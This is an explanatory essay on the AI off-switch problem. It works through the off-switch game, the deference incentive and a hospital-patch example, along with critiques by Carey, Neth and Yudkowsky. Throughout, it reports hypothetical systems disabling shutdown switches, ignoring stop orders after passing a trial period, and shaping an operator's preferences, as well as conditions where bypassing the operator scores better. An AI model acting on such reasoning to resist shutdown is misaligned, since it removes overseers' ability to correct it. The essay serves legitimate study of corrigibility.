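# Deciding whether to switch off an AI system: game theory and formal argumentation

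## The choice between switching off and leaving on

People who run an AI system sometimes have to decide whether to switch it off. This is much like deciding whether to halt a production line on a doubtful reading, except that an AI system may be able to influence the outcome by disabling the switch, withholding information, or arguing that it should stay on. Two fields bear on this decision. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. Formal argumentation, which draws on logic and computer science, studies how to represent reasons and objections as a network and work out which of them to accept. Here, the *operator* is the person or body entitled to switch the system off, and a *shutdown request* is any instruction to stop, whether by button, command or message.

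The idea of controlling an intelligent machine by cutting its power is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on the BBC Third Programme, Alan Turing (1951) raised the possibility that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and supposed that people could perhaps still keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He made this concession after leaving what he calls the rational arguments, while explaining why so many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He argued that people would feel humbled even if they could switch the machine off, but did not discuss whether switching it off would work.

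In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls Turing's reliance on the switch misplaced, which is a little unfair, since Turing's sentence begins with "even if". Russell draws on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent entities will tend to preserve their own existence, whatever their objectives, because they cannot achieve those objectives once they are dead. He illustrates the point with a robot that fetches coffee. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he uses the same example, saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It works through the ways it might fail, finds that someone could switch it off, and disables the switch.

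*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes, and then argues against, the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to protect itself. The coffee argument is a fair reply to that view, since it treats staying on purely as a means to an objective. But it applies only if the machine pursues an objective that shutdown would set back, can foresee the shutdown, and has a way to prevent it that does the objective more good than harm. An ordinary coffee maker meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the first in a loose sense. Evidence about a given AI system is needed to determine whether that system meets them.

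The host of the TED event asked Russell whether designers could simply build in a rule that the system always complies. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool. Few parents would want the child to be able to switch the car off on the road. So even once engineers know how to make a system obey, they still have to work out when it should accept shutdown.

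### A patch on a hospital network

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain the software on its network, and the agent proposes to install a patch. With probability 0.9 the patch works and is worth +10 to the hospital. With probability 0.1 it breaks something important and is worth −40. Switching the agent off is worth 0. The operator also has some evidence from a log that the agent accessed machines it wasn't permitted to. The log could be wrong, or there could be an innocent explanation, but ignoring it would be hard to defend.

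The operator can stop the agent or leave it running. Stopping it means losing a patch that would probably have helped. If the agent is left running, the operator accepts the one-in-ten chance of serious damage, plus whatever risk there may be in an agent that goes where it has no permission to go. The example gives no number for this second risk, and a real operator would seldom have one either.

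The agent can install the patch without asking, defer to the operator, or stop itself. *Deference* means announcing what it intends to do and letting the operator either allow the installation or switch the agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort a system's possible actions in the same way in their off-switch game, a small model of when a system gains by deferring. Their first category includes every way of bypassing the operator, such as disabling the switch.

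The agent and the operator also have different information. The agent has examined the patch, and the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are based on that examination. The operator has the log and may also know relevant facts about the hospital, e.g. that an old infusion pump depends on the software the patch would change.

### Utility, belief and expected utility

The figures +10, −40 and 0 are *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. The unit and the zero point are conventions, as they are for temperature, so −40 means "forty units worse than having the agent off" and doesn't measure money or patients harmed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also set the switched-off outcome at 0. This doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on comparisons between outcomes.

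A *belief* here is a person's or system's degree of confidence in some state of affairs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, the standard account represents these degrees of confidence as probabilities. Saying that the maintenance agent has a belief therefore means only that it uses a probability of 0.9 in choosing what to do, and does not require settling whether it has convictions.

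Utility and belief combine in *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average: take the utility of each possible outcome of an act, multiply it by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and add up the results. For installing the patch without asking, this gives

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 9 − 4 = 5.

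An agent that compared only these two options and maximised expected utility would install the patch rather than stop itself, since 5 is more than 0.

The calculation is easy, but a hospital might still reject its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist measurement on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these apply to the patch. An operator averse to risk may refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 even though the average is positive. Any error in the 0.9 also makes the average wrong, and that figure comes from the agent whose conduct the log gives reason to doubt.

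### Game, strategy and equilibrium

So far the agent has faced a decision under uncertainty with no other player involved. The decision becomes a *game* when each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own, which Pacuit and Roy call strategic interaction in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. If the operator decided about shutdown by tossing a coin, the agent could treat the outcome as a chance event. But an operator who examines the patch before deciding is another player, and the agent's best choice depends on how that player is likely to respond.

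A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise in the game. For example, "allow the patch if my own check finds it sound, and otherwise switch the agent off" is a strategy, while "switch it off" is a single move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the operator's strategy, which they call a policy, as a function that maps each possible value of the system's action to the probability that the operator allows the action.

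The most common kind of *equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose that, unlike in the example, the agent's only objective is to install as many patches as possible, and the operator's strategy is to switch it off whenever it announces a patch. The agent then does best to install patches unannounced. If the agent never announces a patch, the operator gains nothing by adopting a more lenient rule for announcements, because the rule would never apply. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium. Nobody aimed for this outcome, and it is a poor one for the hospital, which would prefer to hear about patches in advance.

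Predicting that players will reach a particular equilibrium requires strong assumptions. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* gives the standard ones, which are that the players have common knowledge of the game's structure and of the fact that every player maximises expected utility. Something is common knowledge when each player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. These assumptions may not hold in the case of the hospital's log. If the agent did go outside its permission, the operator may have been wrong about what it can do or what it is trying to achieve, and therefore about which game the two of them are in. Game theorists can build such doubts into a model, but they have to decide beforehand which doubts to include.

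### Argument and attack

An equilibrium doesn't settle whether the log is a good reason to switch the agent off. To decide that, the operator has to weigh the log against the possible replies to it. The formal theory of how to do this goes back largely to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995). In ordinary use, an *argument* is a claim together with the reasons for it. Dung treats an argument as a point in a network, with no internal structure, whose only properties are which arguments it attacks and which attack it. An *attack* is a one-way relation in which one argument counts against another. The set of arguments together with the list of attacks is an *argumentation framework*.

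In his own example, two people whose countries are at war dispute which side is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that refuses to recognise it. The second replies that the first speaker's government withholds recognition too. These two arguments attack each other, so neither prevails. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which, if true, would justify withholding recognition. This third argument attacks the second and is not itself attacked. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker's two arguments are accepted and the reply is rejected.

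The general principle is that a rational person accepts an argument only if he can defend it, meaning that for every argument attacking it he has another that attacks the attacker. Dung sums this up in an old saying about the one who has the last word. The framework determines exactly what follows from the attacks, but it does not assess whether they are any good. It does not test the charge of terrorism, and the verdict would change if the second speaker found an answer to that charge.

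In the hospital case, one argument for switching off is that the agent appears from the log to have exceeded its permission, so the operator should stop it. One argument for leaving it on is that the patch has a positive expected value, so the agent should install it. These arguments attack each other in the sense that they recommend incompatible decisions, but the second is no reason to doubt the log. An argument that the log is unreliable would instead attack the first argument's premise, and it would count against shutdown even if the patch were worthless. Whoever draws up the framework has to distinguish these kinds of attack before calculating anything, and much of the dispute may already lie in how they do so.

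The two approaches share some mathematics. Dung shows that one of his rules for picking out a set of acceptable arguments (no member attacks another member, and between them they attack everything outside) coincides with the stable solutions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined for games with many players. But a game model of the hospital is used to work out what the agent and the operator will each do, given their aims and information, while an argumentation framework is used to work out which reasons for and against shutdown survive all the objections. An operator can have an unanswerable case for shutting down an agent that has already disabled the switch, or no good reason to stop one that would comply perfectly. How to interpret the results of games is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose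 as the theory prescribes from whether people in fact choose that way, and for an AI system the second question again has to be answered with evidence.

### Pausing, switching off and deleting

"Stopping" the agent can mean pausing it, switching it off or deleting it, and what each side stands to lose depends on which is meant. *Pausing* suspends the agent and keeps its working state, so it can later resume from the same point. *Switching off* ends the running process. The program and its saved files stay in storage, so someone can restart the agent, but it loses whatever it held only in working memory. *Deleting* also removes the stored copies, so nobody can bring the system back unless another copy exists elsewhere.

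Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a single "off" outcome in their model, so setting its value at 0 is harmless. If the operator can switch the agent off, pause it or delete it, at most one of these outcomes can be set at 0 by convention, and the operator has to estimate the values of the others. In the hospital example, switching off is set at 0. A pause might be worth more, if the agent can install the patch tomorrow after someone has read the log properly, and deletion might be worth a good deal less, if the hospital has no other way to maintain its network.

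The coffee argument also changes. A machine that expects a ten-minute pause can still fetch the coffee afterwards, so it has little to gain by preventing the pause, whereas deletion would stop it from ever fetching the coffee. But if the machine expects that nobody will ever press "resume", a pause sets back its objective about as much as deletion would, and its reason to resist is about as strong.

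For the operator, the practical difference between pausing the agent and deleting it is how easily a mistake can be corrected. A log that only suggests a breach may be reason enough to pause the agent for an hour while a colleague checks the entries. It would be a weak reason to delete the agent, and deletion could also destroy the best evidence of what the agent did on the hospital's machines. But a pause can also be risky. If it interrupts an installation, it may leave some machines on the new version and the rest on the old one, with the only process able to finish the job suspended.

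## When a system gains by letting itself be switched off

So far the hospital's maintenance agent has no reason to announce the patch before installing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their off-switch game to find out when a system would have such a reason without a built-in rule to obey. They found that a system gains by deferring when it is trying to maximise the operator's utility, is unsure what that utility is, and expects the operator to choose well. The proof is short, and most of the later dispute is about whether a real system could meet these conditions.

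### Moves and payoffs

The system moves first. It can act at once, defer, or switch itself off. The operator moves only if the system defers. If the operator allows the action, the system does exactly what it announced.

Write U for what the action is worth to the operator. The operator knows U, while the system has only a probability for each value U might take. Both sides receive the same payoff:

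| | Operator switches the system off | Operator allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| System defers | 0 | U |
| System acts at once | U | U |
| System switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Since the system and the operator share the same payoffs, they have no conflict of interest in this game. The system places no value on staying on for its own sake, so it bypasses the operator only if it expects the operator's decision to give the operator a worse result.

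The system may be unsure of U because it doesn't know what the operator cares about or because it doesn't know the facts. The hospital's agent knows that a broken network is bad but doesn't know whether this patch will break it, so its uncertainty is about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focus mainly on uncertainty about preferences, but they point out that even a system with perfect knowledge of the operator's preferences could lack some fact and choose a disastrous action. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The assumption that the operator knows U is a strong one, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives cases in which each side has private information and the system is sometimes better off not deferring, even to a rational operator.

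### The deference incentive

The *deference incentive*, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the system's best alternative. Let π(U) be the probability that the operator allows an action worth U. Deferring then yields U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Here E[…] is the expected value according to the system's beliefs. E[U] is what the system expects from acting at once, 0 is what it gets by switching itself off, and max means the larger of the two.

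It helps to compare deferring with each alternative separately. Deferring differs from acting at once only when the operator presses the switch, and then the payoff is 0 instead of U, a gain of −U. Deferring differs from switching off only when the operator allows the action, and then the gain is U. Because Δ compares deferring with the better alternative, it equals the smaller of the two expected gains:

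Δ = min{E[−U × (1 − π(U))], E[U × π(U)]}.

Now suppose the operator is rational in the game's sense, which means allowing the action when U is at least 0 and pressing the switch when it is negative. The switch then stops only harmful actions, and the two expected gains become

E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0), the expected harm avoided, and

E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), the expected benefit kept.

Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative, and a system facing a rational operator never loses by deferring. If the system assigns a nonzero probability to both the action being good and the action being bad, both quantities are above 0, and deferring is strictly better than either alternative. These two results make up Theorem 1 of the paper.

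For the hospital, we ignore the log and assume that the operator is faultless, meaning they can always tell whether the patch will work. Installing it without asking is still worth 5. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the operator allows the good patch and stops the bad one. So Δ = 9 − 5 = 4. The other formula gives the same answer: the benefit kept is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the harm avoided is 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the smaller is 4.

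Theorem 1 holds for any agent that is not certain, but the size of Δ varies a good deal with the agent's confidence. If the agent puts the chance of success at 0.99, acting is worth 9.5 and deferring 9.9, so Δ is only 0.4, which a small delay or an occasional operator mistake could cancel. At 0.8, acting is worth 0, the agent is indifferent between acting and stopping, and Δ reaches its maximum of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the system's belief about U follows a normal distribution, with Δ growing as the belief spreads out and shrinking as its mean moves away from 0 in either direction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of operator error, and finds that the system's choice depends on just five statistics.

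### Free information, random operators and certainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that chooses now gets the expected value of whichever option looks best now. An agent that first learns which of several pieces of evidence e is true, and then chooses, expects

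Σ p(e) × max E[option | e],

which is the value of the best option given each piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. Good showed that this is never smaller than the value of choosing now. The agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway, so learning cannot make it worse off on average.

With a perfect test report on the patch, the agent would install a sound patch and drop a bad one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Deferring to the faultless operator has the same expected value, because the operator uses the knowledge exactly as the agent would.

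The advantage disappears if the operator's decision carries no information. If the operator still stops one patch in ten but picks which one at random, deferring is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Δ is −0.5. Deferring to the faultless operator, who also stops one patch in ten but always the right one, is worth 9.

If the operator allows every action with the same probability p, deferring is worth p × E[U]. This lies between E[U] and 0, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an operator to lightning. A system that models its operator as a random hazard gains nothing by keeping the switch working, even if it aims at the operator's good.

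A system that is already certain of U also gains nothing from more information. If it is sure that the patch is worth 10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10 × π(10), which is less unless the operator is certain to allow it. If it is sure that the patch is worth −40, switching itself off gives 0 and deferring gives −40 × π(−40), which is less than 0 unless the operator is certain to refuse. By Corollary 1 of the paper, deferring is optimal for a system that is certain of the operator's utility if and only if the operator is rational. (The paper's equation for this has the two cases the wrong way round.) *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model of human error, in which a system that is certain of U also never does best by deferring to an operator who might choose wrongly.

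Even when the operator is rational, a system that is certain of its goal does only as well by deferring as by acting on its own (Corollary 1). *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes such a system as ambivalent, since it already knows what the operator will say and loses nothing by asking. The tie also depends on the system seeing no use for the operator in correcting its mistakes, which Clark (2026) requires in *The Veto Variable* before counting an objective as settled. A system that knows exactly what the hospital wants but is unsure of its own competence still gains from an operator who can catch its errors.

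The argument for deference therefore has four premises, all of which critics have attacked: the system maximises the operator's utility, it is uncertain what that utility is, it treats the operator's choice as evidence about it, and it values evidence.

### Aiming at the operator's utility

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result depends on a system that is already trying to optimise a person's utility, and that building one is "a difficult open problem". Theorem 1 does not apply to a system with some other aim. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that relays a short debate between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the practical difficulty. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good results and letting the training process adjust the system. That process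 has no obvious place for an instruction to maximise the operator's utility while remaining unsure what it is. Russell replied that only systems built on deep learning have this problem, and that future designs might combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly. That may be true, but it implies that the theorem doesn't yet describe systems trained in the usual way.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the different problem that the operator may have no utility function to learn. It relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there may be no true exchange rate between, say, patients' privacy and their safety, in which case observing more won't help the system find one.

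The best reply is that the game needs much less than a complete utility function. The operator only has to rank one announced action against having the system off, and have some idea how much is at stake. A hospital manager who could never assign a value to privacy can still prefer working infusion pumps to broken ones. The reply is weaker for an action that trades privacy against safety. If neither option is better, pressing the switch shows what the operator decided, but the decision may not reflect any value of U.

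Someone also has to choose the rules by which the system infers utility from behaviour. People act against their own interests, change their minds, and want things without wanting the consequences. Astral Codex Ten concludes that designers have only moved the difficulty from specifying utility to specifying how to infer it. Russell objected that by the same reasoning a square-root algorithm would be no better than guessing square roots. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full list of them, but said that nobody has such a rule. He added that a system running a slightly wrong one would still not let people shut it down.

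### Uncertainty that leaves out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a system is uncertain about many things but gives no probability to the one possibility that matters. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of games in which a system and a person share a utility function that only the person knows. The off-switch game belongs to this family.

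In Carey's example, a system can take a safe route worth 1 to the operator or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The operator knows which it is. The system has the correct reward function 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, a programmer's sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system is still uncertain which case it is in, and it assigns the correct probability to each. But it values the risky route at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that route whatever the operator recommends. The sign error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can add at most 1.9, and the game has negative expected value.

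Adding an off switch partway along the risky route doesn't help. Stopping is worth 0, while the faulty system calculates that continuing is worth either 2 or 54. Stopping isn't the right choice under any of its hypotheses, so it can only treat a command to stop as a mistake, and Carey's systems allow for occasional operator mistakes. The same would happen at the hospital if a sign error made the agent count the −40 as +40. It would value the patch at 10 or 40, so its estimates would include no harm for the operator to prevent.

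Carey then hard-codes the system to stop when told to. The operator can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the system takes the other one. This yields 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the operator suffers the loss again. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the working system shut down too, so the operator gets nothing from either. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the system would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if it slightly raises it.

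*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers a partial defence by noting that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, and that the designers of these games never claimed the games would work under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who list the effects of a misspecified model as future work. But Carey's complaint concerns the purpose of a shutdown button, which operators need when other safeguards have failed. One such failure is a system with the wrong objective, and a guarantee that requires a correct objective does not hold in that case, when the operator most needs it.

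According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's answer is to start with a weak prior, meaning initial beliefs that rule almost nothing out. He argues that a system could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. A weak prior would deal with Carey's example, because a system that gave some weight to a sign error in its own reward function could learn from a shutdown command. But Carey doubts that anyone could fully build such a system. Reasoning over every possible world and set of values is computationally intractable, so designers would have to rely on approximations, which could also contain errors.

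Designers also can't simply make the system extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a system for customers with varying preferences, and found that the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. With more uncertainty than that, Δ kept rising, but the system's usefulness fell, and it fell faster when the system had more actions to choose from.

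Checking the system's model against the operator's behaviour doesn't remove the problem either. Carey discusses a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which a system follows orders for a trial period and keeps deferring afterwards if it predicted those orders badly. He imagines a system that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. Each time the operator chooses the good action, the system records a correct prediction. When the trial ends, it repeatedly performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the system passes the test and then ignores every order to stop.

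Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The module must be able to override the system's actions. The system must have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. His examples show that the incentives are the hard part, since even a module that works perfectly is useless if the system can avoid it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system, but does not describe one.

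### The operator's choice as evidence

Even a system with accurate beliefs about what the operator might want can doubt what the operator tells it. In Neth's example, adapted from Russell, an AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she accepts nine times out of ten, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

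Suppose there is a small probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, perhaps because Rob misheard her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this probability is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. The threshold is so low because Δ was only 0.5 to begin with. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

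Rob still satisfies the conditions of Good's theorem, which can seem puzzling. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning, because a Rob that only learns Alice's answer can still book after she says no, while a Rob that defers cannot. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book after a no. It would still put the chance that Alice wanted the room at about 16%, and since booking a wanted room gains 45 on average and booking an unwanted one loses only 5, booking would be worth about 2.8. Learning Alice's answer therefore neither helps nor harms Rob, while deferring is slightly worse than not asking.

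Rob may be right not to follow an answer when it has strong evidence that the answer is mistaken. Neth accepts that this is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to get the system's values exactly right in advance. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which may be no easier.

Neth gives a more serious example, also from Russell, in which a system is confident that it should carry out a climate plan that will permanently turn the sky orange, and doesn't ask first. The doubtful signal may not be the main problem here, because Δ depends on how bad the harm the operator would prevent is, as well as on how probable it is. A system that saw any real chance of a great and irreversible loss would therefore have much more reason to ask than Rob does. Even if it expected a few mistaken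 answers, it would go ahead without asking only if it thought the loss very improbable or not very bad. So in the cases that matter most, much of Neth's objection is the same as Carey's, that the system's prior may be wrong.

To the question of how often systems would fail to defer, Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic and that misleading signals are common among people. The first point shows that the theorem offers no guarantee, but the second does not provide a failure rate, which would depend on what a particular system believes and what is at stake.

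An honest and accurate operator may also reveal too little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses systems that infer a person's goal from the person's actions. If an action is among the best available under two different goals, a system that sees it may never be certain which goal the person has, even if the person never errs. This uncertainty does no harm in the off-switch game, because the operator allows a patch only if it is better than nothing, which is all the system needs to know. It might matter when the system proposes the next patch.

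The game also treats U as fixed before the system makes its proposal. Neth notes that a proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that a system could then gain by making them easier to satisfy. Such a system could influence Alice's answer even if it always deferred to her.

### Valuing evidence

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Neth argues that AI systems may meet neither condition. Designers might build a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do when making decisions, or one that works with ranges of probability because it lacks the evidence for exact figures. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to learn. The first kind, for instance, gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence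 will mislead it.

Conditionalisation is also hard to carry out exactly. The computation is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method for it, so a real system would at best approximate it. A sufficiently advanced system would presumably know this about itself. Neth says that if a system gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

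But these objections have much less force against the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it. If the operator is faultless and the operator's choice takes effect automatically, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever the value of U, this is at least as good as either acting at once or switching off. This holds without exact probabilities or any particular attitude to risk. The system also doesn't need to trust its own updating, because it has no decision left to make after deferring. Neth comes close to the same conclusion in a footnote, noting that aversion to information stops Rob from deferring only if Rob still decides for itself after hearing from Alice.

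How the shutdown works therefore matters to a real operator. Cutting the power stops the system whatever it concludes, but a message asking an AI agent to stop may be just another input that the agent considers before choosing what to do. In that case, Neth's doubts about updating apply in full.

An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that if unusual decision rules make systems unsafe, designers should avoid them. Neth finds this reasonable but sees a significant drawback, because many people are averse to risk and would want a system acting for them to be averse to it too.

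### Learning from another source

A system that values evidence about the operator's utility has no special reason to get that evidence from the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. In their game, the operator's decision is the only source of information about that utility. If there were another source, the system might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

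Suppose that the hospital's agent can try the patch on an exact copy of the network. If the trial is always accurate and doesn't reduce the payoff, the agent can disable the switch, run the trial, and install the patch only if it works. This is worth 9, the same as deferring to a faultless operator, so Δ falls from 4 to 0. If the trial reduces the payoff by 1, Δ is 1. As long as the operator is faultless and the agent learns the operator's true utility, another source of information can remove the agent's reason to defer, but it cannot make deferring worse than disabling the switch. Deferring can be worse only if the operator can make mistakes or the agent ends up with a utility that differs from the operator's.

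A system can gain information by staying on. In an example from *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a system plays 100 rounds and has two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the operator tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that this action is bad, but 99 rounds are left, and if it stays on it can ask about the other action. The best policy for the operator's utility is therefore to do nothing for the moment and ignore the order. The post's remedy is to let the operator say "wait" as well. An operator who rejects the bad action but still has a use for the system can then say "wait", so an order to shut down indicates that no other action is worth trying.

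Yudkowsky's version of the objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, concerns a system whose method of learning human values is flawed. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a machine that is set on making paperclips and is unsure only which colour people prefer. The machine benefits from people's answers about colour, but once it has them it has no reason to let people switch it off. If it can foresee this, it has reason to protect itself from the start.

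Russell replied that such a machine is certain of something false, namely that people want paperclips, and that a weak prior would prevent this certainty. He also replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action that the system can announce. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, people have no reason to object. If it might do harm, e.g. by blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, the system has the usual reason to ask first.

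Yudkowsky answered that a system stops deferring once it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then chooses its action by averaging over the remaining possibilities. Russell's point about announcing the action is correct within the game, because disabling the switch to keep observing is another action whose value to the operator the system doesn't know. But his point assumes that the system's hypotheses include the possibility that people are right to want the switch, which isn't true of a machine that is uncertain only about the colour of the paperclips.

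The two also disagree about how much an error would matter. Russell suggested that a system whose learned utility function secured 99.9% of the achievable value would probably leave people far better off than they could manage unaided. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that anyone can now state to produce a utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Theorem 1 cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that the system's beliefs about U are sound.

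## Operator error, costly questions and private information

In the off-switch game described so far, the operator knows what the action is worth, always chooses correctly, and spends no time or effort answering. Real operators misread reports, have other work to do, and lack some of the facts the system has. Each of these changes the deference incentive, Δ, and a system with exactly the operator's goals may then do better not to ask.

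### An operator who sometimes chooses wrongly

Suppose the hospital's operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the patch is good or bad. A good patch, worth 10, then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one, worth −40, goes ahead with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−40) = 9 − 13e.

Installing the patch without asking is still worth 5, so deferring is better only if e is below 4/13, or about 0.31. Δ is 1.4 if the operator is wrong one time in five, and −1.2 if the operator is wrong two times in five.

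As in Neth's hotel example, the error rate at which the agent stops asking the operator falls as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent gives the patch a 0.99 chance of working, it stops asking once the error rate reaches about 4%. If it gives the patch a 0.8 chance, any operator who does better than a coin toss is worth asking. The same operator can therefore be worth asking about one patch but not another.

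A fixed error rate is crude, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a *noisily rational* operator, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone the operator is. As β approaches 0, the operator becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. For any β in between, most mistakes concern actions whose value is close to 0. At β = 10, the hospital's operator allows 73% of good patches and less than 2% of bad ones, and deferring is worth about 6.5. Deferring stops being worthwhile at a β of about 21.4, where the operator allows 61% of good patches and 13% of bad ones.

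Their example of an operator well past this boundary is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, much like the case Russell gave at TED. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to the school. A toddler would struggle to notice a driving fault, let alone respond sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore think that a responsibly designed car would not let the child switch it off. They add that their argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

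The example is convincing because everyone agrees that toddlers are not competent operators. But the calculation uses the system's own estimate of β, so a system that underrates a competent operator will bypass that operator for the same reason.

If the system's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is an exact formula for Δ (Theorem 2 of the paper):

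Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

C is the event that the operator overrules the system's best guess. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the operator is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more. The first term is what the system gains because the operator's choice depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if the operator overruled it at random. Deferring is better as long as the gain is larger than the loss. If μ is 0, the system would lose nothing by being overruled at random, so deferring is best even with a very poor operator. If Δ is negative, the system acts at once when μ is positive and switches itself off when μ is negative.

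The hospital agent's belief has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. If we replace it with a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and assume the operator makes no errors, Δ is 5.66 − 1.85 = 3.81, close to the true value of 4. But the normal distribution implies a 37% chance that the patch does harm, while the chance under the agent's actual belief is 10%.

### Five statistics

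Wängberg and colleagues consider normal beliefs and this kind of noise often unrealistic, and in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* they do without both. Since the operator has only two options, any mistake means choosing the worse one. They therefore model a fallible operator as a perfectly rational player who has the operator's real utility function with some probability, and its exact opposite otherwise. This lets them use standard game theory, which assumes rational players. The system's choice then depends on five statistics, all of which describe its own beliefs:

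| Statistic | What it does | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| P, the probability that the action is good | Sets how often there is a benefit to lose or a harm to avoid | 0.9 |
| G, the average value of a good action | Sets the size of the benefit | 10 |
| B, the average value of a bad action | Sets the size of the harm | −40 |
| r₊, the probability that the operator chooses correctly when the action is good | Sets how much of the benefit survives asking | 1 − e |
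| r₋, the probability that the operator chooses correctly when the action is bad | Sets how much of the harm asking prevents | 1 − e |

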